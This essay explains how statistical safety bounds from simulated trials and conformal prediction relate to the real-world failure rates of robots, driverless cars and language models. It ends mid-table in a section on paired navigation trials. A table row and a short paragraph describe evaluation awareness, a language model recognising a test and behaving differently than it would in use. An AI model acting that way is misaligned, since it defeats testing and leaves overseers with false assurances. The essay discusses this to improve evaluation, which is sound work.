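# Do statistical guarantees from simulated tasks carry over to deployed AI systems?

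## What a bound from simulated trials says and what it assumes

A statistical safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper limit on how often the system fails, together with a level of confidence in that limit. Developers of robots, driverless cars and language models usually obtain such limits from simulators or benchmark tests, where failures do no harm and a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. A limit obtained this way is a *simulation bound*. The mathematics behind it is old and sound, but whether the bound still holds once the system is deployed among real roads, objects and users is a separate, empirical question.

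Take a warehouse robot that completes 3,000 simulated runs without dropping a package. Its developer concludes, with 95% confidence, that it drops a package in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. To get there, let q be the probability of failure in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)^n. A large q makes a clean record improbable, so the developer looks for the value of q at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

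(1 − q)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q is about 3/3,000, or 0.001 (the exact solution is 0.000998). In general, zero failures in n runs gives a 95% bound of roughly 3/n when n is a hundred or more, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) uses the same figures in a planning exercise, saying that anyone who wants a bound of 0.001 should run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best". A bound of one in a million takes three million clean runs, which explains much of the appeal of simulation.

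Clean records are a special case. If the robot fails k times in n runs, the developer replaces the chance of zero failures with the chance of k or fewer, and solves

Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i) = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of n. The solution is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1934. One failure in 3,000 runs moves the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%; two failures move it to 0.21%, and five to 0.35%. With few trials the bound sits far above the observed rate. In an example from NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, 4 of 20 sampled items are defective. The observed rate is 20%, and the 95% upper bound is 40%.

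"Exact" here means that the procedure never falls short of its stated confidence level, as several popular approximations do. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) applies the bound to robots by treating the simulator as "an elaborate random number generator" whose every run yields a success or a failure. The robot's complexity does not affect the calculation, so a hand with 20 joints and a thermostat get the same bound if they succeed in the same number of runs out of the same total.

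### The two numbers in the claim

The developer's sentence about the warehouse robot contains two probabilities, and as Scholz points out, they concern different risks. The 0.1% is a bound on how often the robot will fail in future runs "under the same set of conditions". The 95% is the confidence level, which limits how often a lucky sample leads to a false bound. For example, a robot that fails in 0.2% of runs has about one chance in 400 of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, and its developer would then announce a false bound in good faith.

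The 95% therefore describes the procedure. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which succeeds in a fixed share of repeated samples, from the particular interval it produces, which is fixed once the data are in. The bound of 0.1% is either true or false, and the 95% is not the probability that it is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that the procedure is only sure to succeed at the stated rate if its model is valid, and that every such model rests on "a complex web of assumptions" about how the data arose and how someone chose which results to present.

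The simulator's accuracy is one of those assumptions, and the confidence level does not cover it. The formula takes three inputs: the number of runs, the number of failures and the chosen confidence level. A crude simulator and an excellent one therefore give the same bound for the same count. Extra runs bring the bound closer to the failure rate inside the simulator, whatever the rate outside it may be. (If developers can put a limit on the mismatch, they can widen the bound to allow for it.)

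Vincent and colleagues tested such a bound on a simulated walking robot. They computed an upper bound on its failure rate 1,000 times, each time from a fresh batch of 100 runs at 80% confidence, and compared the bounds with the failure rate over 10,000 runs. At least 80% of the bounds lay above that rate, as the theorem predicts. Because the 10,000 runs came from the same simulator as the batches of 100, the experiment confirms the sampling arithmetic but does not test whether the simulator resembles any real robot.

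### Conformal prediction

Many guarantees in robotics come from *conformal prediction* rather than from counting failures. This method uses past errors to build prediction sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate.

Suppose a driverless car's software predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and the developer wants a circle around that point that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time. The developer takes 99 recorded walks that weren't used to train the predictor, measures the prediction error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for choosing which error to use as the radius, in this case the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.6 metres, the circle gets a radius of 0.6 metres. If nothing distinguishes the next pedestrian's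 error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when they are all sorted together, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which would put the pedestrian inside the circle.

The 95% still holds if the predictor is bad, but the errors and the circle are large. Longer predictions need more data. To cover 20 successive moments at once, Lindemann and colleagues divide the 5% allowance by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each moment. The method then needs at least 399 recorded walks to return a finite circle. Their planner steers the car clear of the circles.

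The bound depends on the condition "if nothing distinguishes the new error", which is formally called *exchangeability*: shuffling the test cases and the future cases would not change their joint probabilities. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that this is weaker than independence. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. It is still a strong assumption for a deployed machine. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a conformal failure alarm and tested it on data from two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Successive moments of one robot's work resemble each other, so they reduced each whole run to a single score. This removes that difficulty but not the others they list: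 changing surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors all shift the data, and the guarantee then no longer strictly holds. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that for motion planners "these guarantees collapse" once the deployment environment departs from the training environment.

### Seven assumptions

A low failure rate in the simulator implies a low failure rate in use only if seven assumptions hold. Later sections use the names below to identify which assumption failed.

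| Assumption | What has to be true | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Representative conditions | Trial situations come from the *deployment distribution*, the mix of situations the system meets in use, with their frequencies | A driverless car's test set contains few night-time roadworks, and its city is full of them |
| Faithful environment | The simulated world responds to the system as the real one would | A simulated cardboard box stays rigid in a gripper that would crush a real one |
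| Valid outcome measure | What the test scores as failure is what counts as failure in use | An automatic grader passes a chatbot's fluent but wrong advice on a drug dose |
| Independent trials | One failure does not make others more likely | A faulty map reaches every car in a fleet on the same morning |
| No uncorrected selection | The developer did not choose or tune the system on the trials that supply the bound | A team tries 100 robot controllers and quotes the bound of the luckiest |
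| Unchanged system | The software in service, and the people it relies on, are those that went through the test | A company rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions after the safety tests |
| Same behaviour under test | The system acts in a test as it would act in use | A language model recognises an artificial scenario and refuses a request it would otherwise grant |

Researchers tend to state only some of these assumptions in published theorems. Vincent and colleagues state two premises, that the simulator exactly represents what the robot will meet and that runs are independent and identically distributed, and they concede that these "will never exactly hold in practice". The first premise combines representative conditions with a faithful environment, but a simulator can have one without the other. For example, a simulator with perfect physics may still start the robot in the wrong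 places.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a guarantee that amounts to the exact binomial bound from k failures in a set of test runs. It assumes that the starting states are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the test conditions must be representative of deployment. That may be easy to arrange for a controller on a test bench, but it would take a survey of homes for a home robot. Greenland and colleagues describe sampling assumptions in general as "deceptively simple to write down mathematically".

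A simulated environment is hardest to make faithful when it includes other people. Lindemann and colleagues assume in their theorem that the car's movements do not alter the distribution the pedestrians follow. They regard this as approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. It is less plausible for a car that has to nudge its way through a crowd, because real people may step back from the car, which recorded pedestrians cannot do.

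Drug trials have a similar problem with the outcome measure, since "no serious adverse effects were seen" may mean only that nobody looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* lists three things to check about any count of zero: how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A related mistake is to read a guarantee about one kind of error as a guarantee about another. Ward and colleagues set their alarm's threshold using only normal runs, so it has a guaranteed limit on false alarms but not on the share of real failures it misses, which matters more for safety.

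When trials depend on each other, the effective sample is smaller than the number of trials. If the warehouse robot's 3,000 runs are 30 layouts with 100 trivial variations each, and the robot either handles every variation of a layout or fails them all, the developer has only 30 independent results. The valid bound is then 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Choosing a controller by its bound does comparable damage to the guarantee. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own batch of runs and its own bound, and a developer who deploys the one with the lowest bound. That bound is lowest only because its batch was the luckiest. Since the controllers share the same true failure rate, the lowest bound holds only when all 100 do. If each holds with exactly 95% probability, the chance of that is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Raising each bound's confidence level to 99.95% restores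 95% confidence in the lowest one, and 3,000 runs without a failure still give a bound of 0.25%. The developer could also compute a new bound from fresh runs of the chosen controller.

After an update, the deployed system is no longer the one that was tested, even if the update was meant to improve safety. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with groups of machines that plan around one another using conformal safety margins. It notes that new margins change how the machines move, which changes the errors the margins were supposed to cover, so the original guarantee may no longer hold.

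The last assumption is hardly an issue for a simple robot controller, which cannot tell a test from a real task, but a language model may be able to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes how the model behaves, running more tests of the same sort does not help.

Before deployment, developers can check their own records for selection and, to a large extent, for dependence. The other five assumptions concern the world outside the test or how the system behaves there, and more simulated trials will not settle them.

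### Published bounds, internal estimates and implied claims

We can't tell whether a guarantee held without knowing what the developer claimed. A *published bound* is a figure the developer published before deployment, with its trials and confidence level. An *internal estimate* is a failure rate that the developer calculated and relied on, and that outsiders learned of later or only in part. An *implied claim* has no number. A company that tests a system and then releases it implies that it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

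Many companies never published a formal bound before they deployed, so much of the evidence from real products concerns the two weaker kinds of claim. A single accident does not refute a published bound of 0.1%, which is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million runs. Refuting it requires a count of both failures and runs. An implied claim has no figure to refute, but a serious failure can still show that the tests missed something, and often which assumption failed.

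### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how much of a bound still holds under a mismatch of a given size between simulation and reality, but not how large the mismatch is. To find out, researchers use *paired trials*, in which they run the same situation in simulation and in reality and compare the outcomes. These trials measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between simulated and real results for the same system. They are the cleanest test of whether a simulated environment is faithful, but they cover a limited set of situations because real trials are slow and researchers choose what to test.

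A developer can test all the assumptions at once by predicting how often a model will misbehave, releasing it, and counting how often it does. A close match is strong evidence for all of them together, at least for behaviour common enough to count, but a mismatch leaves open which assumption failed. Trials with real users test fewer assumptions. They replace the benchmark's stand-in for a person, or its automatic score, with real people and real work, so they mainly test whether the benchmark's conditions are representative and its outcome measure is valid.

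Fleet statistics record failures per mile in actual service, which is the rate that a bound for a driverless car is meant to limit, but measuring the rarest harms takes an enormous number of miles. Case reports cannot yield a rate because they do not count how much the system was used. They also over-represent failure, because people seldom investigate a system that works as predicted. However, a good investigation can trace an accident back to the assumption that failed.

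## How much of a bound survives a mismatch between simulation and reality

If a developer knows the maximum mismatch between a simulator's results and real ones, they can correct a simulation bound by adding that mismatch to it. The corrected bound is provably valid and easy to compute. But the size of the mismatch depends on how the system performs in reality, and simulated runs provide no information about that.

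### Adding the mismatch to the bound

Vincent and colleagues prove their bounds for a simulator that exactly matches reality, then work out what happens if it doesn't. They assign each run a cost, which can be a measured quantity such as a stopping distance, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For each cost level x, let F_sim(x) be the probability that a simulated run costs x or less, and F_real(x) the same probability for a real run. The mismatch is the largest value, over all x, of

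F_sim(x) − F_real(x)

and α is an upper limit on it. Statisticians call this quantity the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. It is one-sided because it counts only the ways in which reality is worse than the simulation. When the only costs are 0 and 1, it is just the real failure rate minus the simulated one, so an α of 1% means that the real robot fails in at most one more run per hundred than the simulated robot.

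To allow for a mismatch, Vincent and colleagues put q − α in place of the failure probability q in the equation for the exact binomial bound. The solution moves up by exactly α:

robust bound = old bound + α

The warehouse robot with no failures in 3,000 simulated runs had a bound of 0.1%. With an α of 1%, the bound rises to 1.1%. With 30,000 failure-free runs it would be 1.01%, but no amount of simulation can bring it below 1%.

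α is added to the bound in percentage points, so it loosens the lowest bounds most in relative terms. If α is 1 percentage point, a bound of 20% rises to 21%, while a bound of 0.1% rises to 1.1%, eleven times its original size.

Other measures of performance have similar corrections. To find a stopping distance that 95% of real runs stay under when α is 1%, a developer computes an upper bound on the distance that 96% of simulated runs stay under. For an average cost, the correction is to assume that a share α of real runs incur the worst possible cost. If the worst accident costs $100,000, an α of 1% raises the bound on the average cost per run by at most $1,000.

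### What happens if the developer ignores the mismatch

A developer who doesn't add α still gets a bound, but its real confidence level is lower than the stated one. Suppose a robot fails in 0.05% of simulated runs and 0.15% of real ones. If the developer sees no failures in 3,000 simulated runs, the 95% upper bound is 0.1%, which is below the real failure rate. A single failure raises the bound to 0.16%, just above the real rate. The chance of seeing no failures is about 22%, so the bound holds with a probability of only about 78%. If the real failure rate is 0.25%, the bound holds only when the simulated runs include at least three failures, which has a probability of 19%.

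Running more simulations makes the bound less likely to cover the real rate. With 30,000 runs, the bound settles close to the simulated rate of 0.05% and has less than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the real rate of 0.15%. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness. They advise against using a deliberately loose bound to protect against mismatch, since the developer can state the allowance for mismatch openly as α.

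The researchers tested the robust bound on a simulated walking robot by changing how much its starting position varied. They allowed for changes in the failure rate of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and each bound kept its stated confidence whenever the actual change stayed within its allowance. In a related test on a simulated running robot, some changes raised the confidence even though the formula, which covers the worst case, predicted a loss. "Reality" in both tests was the same simulator with a different setting, so the researchers could compute the true failure rate and check α against it.

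### Why simulated runs cannot supply α

Suppose two warehouses buy the same robot. In one, the cardboard is dry and as stiff as the simulated boxes, while in the other it is damp and crushes easily. Any figure that the developer computes from the 3,000 simulated runs is the same for both warehouses, but α is close to zero in the first and may be large in the second.

Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying α "is problem-dependent and may be challenging". Rahaman and colleagues need a similar number for their motion planner and write that it is impossible to know without prior knowledge.

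A natural response is to vary the simulator's settings and measure how much the failure rate changes. This shows how sensitive the robot is to friction, say, but it limits α only if reality lies within the range of settings. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) makes that assumption explicit. It proves that a controller trained with domain randomisation, where each simulated episode has different physical settings, can do nearly as well in reality as the best possible controller, without any real training data.

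Their result concerns reward lost relative to the best controller, not the difference between simulated and real results. In a task of H steps, a controller can lose at most H. If the simulator has a finite number of clearly distinguishable settings, the loss grows only as the cube of log H, because the controller can use its memory of earlier steps to work out which setting it is in. Two assumptions limit what this means for safety. One of the simulator's settings must describe the real world exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover damp cardboard if every setting has rigid boxes. The controller must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, which excludes accidents that it can't undo. The paper also shows that without this second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

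Real trials can supply α, but a small α takes a lot of them. If the simulated failure rate is practically zero, showing from real runs alone that α is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean real runs, by the rule of three. Those runs would establish a bound of 0.1% on their own, and the developer would not need the simulator. (Methods that combine simulated and real results can do better, and a later section covers them.)

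### Conformal prediction under a shift

Conformal guarantees lose coverage in much the same way as failure bounds lose validity. The usual measure of the shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on when optimisation software can stop searching, gives the direct counterpart of "old bound plus α". If the distance is at most 1%, coverage falls by at most 1 percentage point, so a circle that contains a pedestrian 95% of the time would still do so at least 94% of the time. For the coverage of one particular calibration set, the paper subtracts a further term for sampling error. Collecting more calibration data shrinks that term but not the 1 point subtracted for the shift.

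Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, where some calibration cases can resemble the new case more than others. For each calibration case, they consider how much the joint distribution of the prediction errors would change if that case swapped places with the new one. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of these changes. Because the bound depends only on the errors, a shift in the data that doesn't affect them doesn't reduce coverage. For example, a pedestrian predictor that ignores buses keeps its coverage when a city repaints them.

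The developer fixes the weights in advance and gives more weight to the cases that probably resemble the new one, usually the recent ones. Suppose cases are independent, their distribution moves by at most 0.01% at each time step, and each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, the loss is at most 0.99^k once k new cases have come in. That bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300, so a developer whose system enters a new city needs many cases from that city before the guarantee is useful.

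Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. With a 90% target, the ordinary version covered 85.2% of the 3,444 outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the same data into a random order, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary version covered 89.9%, so the lost coverage came from drift over time. Coverage fell further when they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict 2020 US presidential election results in counties elsewhere, where the ordinary version covered only 74.3%.

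The theorem places no conditions on the data, but its bound is useless if the distances are large. Barber and colleagues add that no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the earlier data. They also point out that the loss is additive, so it matters a lot when error rates are very low, just as α does for a failure bound of 0.1%.

#### Shifts of a known kind

If the developer knows exactly how the mix of situations has changed, weighting the calibration data can remove the loss altogether. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Tibshirani and colleagues for *covariate shift*, in which some situations become more or less common but the probability of each outcome in a given situation stays the same. Suppose night-time roadworks make up 2% of the calibration data and 10% of a city's traffic. Each roadworks case gets a weight of 10/2 = 5, and every other case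 gets 90/98, about 0.92. If these ratios are right, the guarantee holds in the city.

Reweighting the simulated tasks corrects for unrepresentative conditions, but it can't correct for an unfaithful environment, where the same situation leads to different outcomes than it would in reality. If simulated cardboard boxes don't crush as real ones do, counting the tasks that involve them more or less heavily won't fix that.

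#### Shifts of limited size

Robust conformal prediction needs less detail about the shift. The developer sets a limit r on its size, and the method enlarges the prediction sets until they reach the target coverage for every distribution within that limit. Rahaman and colleagues built a motion planner on this idea and tested it in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They made ten environments with progressively larger shifts and aimed for 90% coverage. A planner calibrated only on the original environment often collided when it kept to the plan it made at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even where coverage was poor. The robust planners kept coverage at 90% and almost never collided.

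They set r using recorded data from the new environment or, if there were none, from the most similar environments that had some. Their guarantee therefore depends on data from the deployment distribution or close to it. The deployment environment was another simulator setting, as in Vincent and colleagues' tests. They leave for future work the shifts caused by other road users reacting to the car, which are the hardest to reproduce from recordings.

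A developer without such data could set r very high, but the prediction sets would soon become too large to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures this effect for software that classifies corrupted images. As one of its two allowances for shift increases, the sets grow steeply until they approach the set of all classes, which always contains the right answer but gives the user no information. For one of the methods it compares, the paper uses a radius of 0.02 and describes this as a design choice, not a certified value.

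Sometimes the developer causes the shift, as when new safety margins change how a group of machines moves. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* analyses such a shift by comparing the errors that the same random events would produce under the old and new margins. It is easier to study than a change in the outside world because the developer's own software causes it.

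### Failures that the average conceals

A guarantee of average coverage can hold while the system fails most of the time on one class, which for a driverless car might be wheelchair users. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calibrated an image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 98.1%, but coverage for the worst of the 65 classes was 19.2%.

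Setting a separate threshold for each class sometimes helps. In the clip-art test, it raised coverage for the worst class to 86.4%, while the average prediction set grew from 1.6 labels to 3.3. It did almost nothing for a classifier of human actions that was moved to a dataset from different sensors, where average coverage was about 50% and coverage for the worst class stayed at practically zero. Han and colleagues found no statistic in the original thresholds that a developer could have used to predict which of these would happen.

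They also prove that even an unlimited amount of unlabelled data from the new environment is not enough, in general, to choose the right threshold for including a label. Suppose a car's cameras record many blurred shapes at dusk. In one possible city the shapes are all shopping trolleys, and in another some are wheelchair users, but the images are identical. The classifier gives "wheelchair user" a poor score on blurred shapes, so the second city needs a looser threshold to include that label often enough. In the first city, the looser threshold would add the label to trolleys for no benefit. A method that uses only the images must set the same threshold in both cities, so it either leaves out wheelchair users too often in the second or returns needlessly large sets of labels in the first.

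People can resolve this by labelling some of the new images. For 90% coverage across 60 classes, with 95% confidence that all the thresholds hold together, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labelled examples of each class, or 4,440 in total. With fewer, it returns an infinite threshold for at least one class. Its prediction sets are 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels with 79 examples per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149, though ordinary calibration doesn't provide the joint guarantee. Halving the error in the thresholds takes roughly four times as many labels.

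Rare classes require even more labelling, because labellers must first find examples of them. If wheelchair users appear in one image in 10,000, collecting 74 examples at random means labelling about 740,000 images.

The impossibility result applies when the relation between old and new data is unrestricted. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower limit on average coverage from unlabelled data by assuming a limit on how much the appearance of each class can change. In their image tests, the method recovered some of the lost coverage and returned larger prediction sets. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes no such assumption about the shift, but it requires recent labelled data from the new environment to train a second model that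 finds the inputs on which the old model is likely to fail.

### How many independent runs a test contains

Even a perfect simulator gives a misleading bound if its runs are not independent. Engineers often write a limited number of scenario templates and then generate variants by changing speeds, positions or wording. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with people from the same household, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their correction, due to Leslie Kish, to language models. If n runs come in groups of m, they contain about as much information as

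n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike than runs from different templates, and 1 if all the variants of a template pass or fail together.

If a test has 10,000 runs, with 100 variants of each of 100 templates, and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The test then counts as about 198 independent runs. If no run failed, the bound would be 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 runs were independent. If ρ were 1, the test would count as only 100 independent runs, one per template, just as the warehouse robot's 3,000 runs counted as only 30, one per layout.

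In practice, ρ can be well above 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance questions for language models, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, so several thousand questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Three leading models that had seemed to differ slightly became statistically indistinguishable.

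Correcting for correlation between prompts can also change whether a test is large enough to certify a model as safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if certification requires 299 prompts with no harmful response, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough if its prompts are approximately independent. If they fell into 52 groups of ten with a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 95 independent prompts, which is too few.

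*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that for a threshold, the correlation ρ has to describe whether results fall on the same side of the threshold, not whether the underlying scores are similar. Noonan constructs an example in which the scores have zero correlation but the pass-or-fail results have a correlation of 0.44. The effective size of a dataset can also depend on the quantity being estimated. One dataset of about 1,000 rows was worth 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile.

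Noonan also warns that the formula matches variances and doesn't give an exact sample size to use in a guarantee. The difference is large when there are no failures. Suppose again that 100 templates with 100 variants each produce no failures, and that ρ is 0.5. If a few templates are faulty and each of these fails in half its variants, the 95% bound is about 1.5%, as the formula suggests. If the failure rate instead varies between templates according to a beta distribution, a common choice in statistics, the bound is about 0.6%. The developer can't tell from a clean record which of these is right. They also can't estimate ρ from it, because ρ measures how failures cluster and there are none. They have to take ρ from earlier versions of the system that did fail, or avoid needing it by counting only one randomly chosen variant per template. That leaves 100 independent clean runs and a bound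 of 3%, whatever ρ is, provided the templates are independent draws from the situations the system will meet.

### Choosing the best of many controllers

Vincent and colleagues prove that if m controllers each have a bound that holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and each bound comes from its own runs, the lowest bound holds with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^m. The 100 identical controllers in the previous section are the worst case for selection, because the lowest of their 95% bounds holds with a probability of only 0.95^100, about 0.6%. If one controller's costs are always lower than the others', the developer will choose it whichever runs are sampled, and its bound still holds with the full 95% probability.

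Since the developer doesn't know which case applies, the paper's correction guards against the worst one. It replaces the error rate δ of each bound with

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

which statisticians know as the Šidák correction. For 100 controllers, it gives the 99.95% quoted earlier. If the developer tests all the controllers in the same set of simulated environments, their results are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply. Dividing δ by m, the Bonferroni correction, still works and gives nearly the same figure.

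Vincent and colleagues tested whether the correction matters in practice, using a simulated robot hand that turns an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They prepared 20 plans, ran each 30 times, and chose the plan with the lowest bound on its cost. The bound was meant to hold with 80% confidence. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, but the uncorrected bound did not.

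The correction is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 3,000 clean runs each, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound from 0.25% to 0.41%. But the correction requires an accurate count of the candidates tried. A team that discards failed designs without recording them, or keeps adjusting a controller until the same test comes out clean, has no m to put into the formula, so it needs fresh runs of the final version.

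Fresh simulated runs remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if the chosen controller did well because of a fault in the simulator. For example, if simulated boxes never get crushed, a search through thousands of controllers can favour one that squeezes very hard, and that controller will keep doing well in every new batch of simulated runs. Its α may be much larger than a typical candidate's, so an α measured on an earlier controller may be too small for it.

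### Which numbers a developer can obtain

Most of these results are theorems that hold if the developer supplies the right number, and they differ in how hard that number is to get. The effective sample size is an exception, because it is only an approximation when used in a bound.

| Result | What the developer has to know | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for selection | The number of candidates | The developer's own records |
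| Effective sample size | ρ, the clustering of failures within templates | Earlier tests that include failures |
| Weighted conformal prediction for a covariate shift | How common each situation is in use | A survey of the deployment distribution |
| Weighted conformal prediction for gradual drift | How fast conditions change | Past data, if the future resembles them |
| Coverage of every class under an unrestricted shift | The true class of enough new cases | People who label data from deployment |
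| Robust conformal prediction | r, the largest possible shift | Recorded outcomes from deployment |
| Robust failure bound | α, the excess of real failures over simulated ones | Real trials of the same system |

The survey in the third row takes less work than real trials because it needs only how often each situation occurs, not what the system did in it. However, it can't check the method's assumption that the outcomes in each situation are the same in reality as in the simulator.

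Neither Vincent and colleagues nor Rahaman and colleagues measured α or r for a physical machine. Chen and colleagues didn't need to, because they assume that the simulator includes the real world. Researchers have since used paired trials to measure the gap between simulation and reality for particular robots and cars. But to support a bound of 0.1%, a developer would have to know α to within a fraction of 0.1%.

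## Robots and cars tested both in simulation and in the real world

Paired trials of robots and cars give results that look contradictory at first. Some researchers conclude that simulation predicts reality well, and others that it hardly predicts it at all. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate three things that can carry over from a simulator:

- The *ranking* transfers if the systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality.
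- The *rate* transfers if a system fails about as often in reality as in simulation.
- The *bound* transfers if the real failure rate stays below the upper limit that the developer computed from simulated runs.

Suppose three delivery robots fail in 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% of simulated runs, and in 1%, 4% and 20% of real ones. The simulator ranks the robots correctly, so it is a good guide to which one to buy, but it underestimates how often they fail. A simulation-based bound of 0.1% on the best robot's failure rate would be too low by a factor of ten. If the simulator is harder than reality, a bound can hold even when the simulated and real rates differ. Researchers who build simulators mostly test the ranking, because they want to know which design to develop further, but a safety claim needs a bound that holds in the real world.

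### Navigation inside buildings

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room in 3D, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation controllers in both the real room and the simulated copy. A controller had to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point within 200 steps. Each controller made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the copy, with the same starting points and goals. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

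Habitat had recently hosted a competition entirely in simulation. Nobody had published a bound, but holding the competition implied that its winners would also do well on a robot. With the competition's settings, nearly all the controllers succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. On a finer score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

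Any controller with no failures in its 45 simulated runs would have had the same 95% upper bound on its simulated failure rate, 6.4%, regardless of how it performed in the real room.

The simulator's main fault was how it handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along walls when it touched them, whereas the real one stops. Some controllers had learned through trial and error to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space the real robot couldn't enter. This broke one of the seven assumptions, that the environment is faithful. Sliding also raised the scores of controllers that had trained without it. One of these, which relied on a colour camera, scored 0.69 on the finer measure with sliding on, 0.42 with sliding off, and 0.44 on the real robot.

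With sliding off, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.84, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The average difference between simulated and real scores on the finer measure fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so the rate transferred better too. However, Kadian and colleagues chose these settings from 22 combinations by looking for the highest correlation on the same nine controllers, so 0.84 is probably somewhat too high. With so few controllers, the usual approximation also gives a wide 95% interval for that correlation, from about 0.4 to 0.97. The mechanism, which is easy to understand, is a stronger reason to turn sliding off than the exact figure. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), turned sliding off so that its controllers couldn't exploit it.

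One laboratory room with cardboard obstacles says little about homes. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, took a robot to six homes that it had never seen and asked it to find objects such as a couch or a toilet. They compared three kinds of controller:

- The classical one builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area until it sees the object.
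- The modular one also builds a map, but a learned component chooses where to look.
- The end-to-end one is a single neural network that turns camera images directly into movements.

The modular, classical and end-to-end controllers each made 60 runs in real homes, and the simulated comparison consisted of 1,093 runs in 20 scanned homes. The modular controller's success rate rose from 81% in simulation to 90% in the real homes, and the classical controller's rose from 78% to 80%, but the end-to-end controller's fell from 77% to 23%.

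The 77% and 23% in that last comparison come from two different networks. The 77% belongs to the end-to-end variant that did best in simulation. Before testing in the six homes, Gervet and colleagues tried four variants in one home and in a scanned copy of it, and chose the one that did best in the real home. That variant's success rate in simulation was 48%, so the same network dropped from 48% to 23%.

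| End-to-end variant | 20 simulated homes | Scanned copy of one home | The same home in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 80% | 0% |
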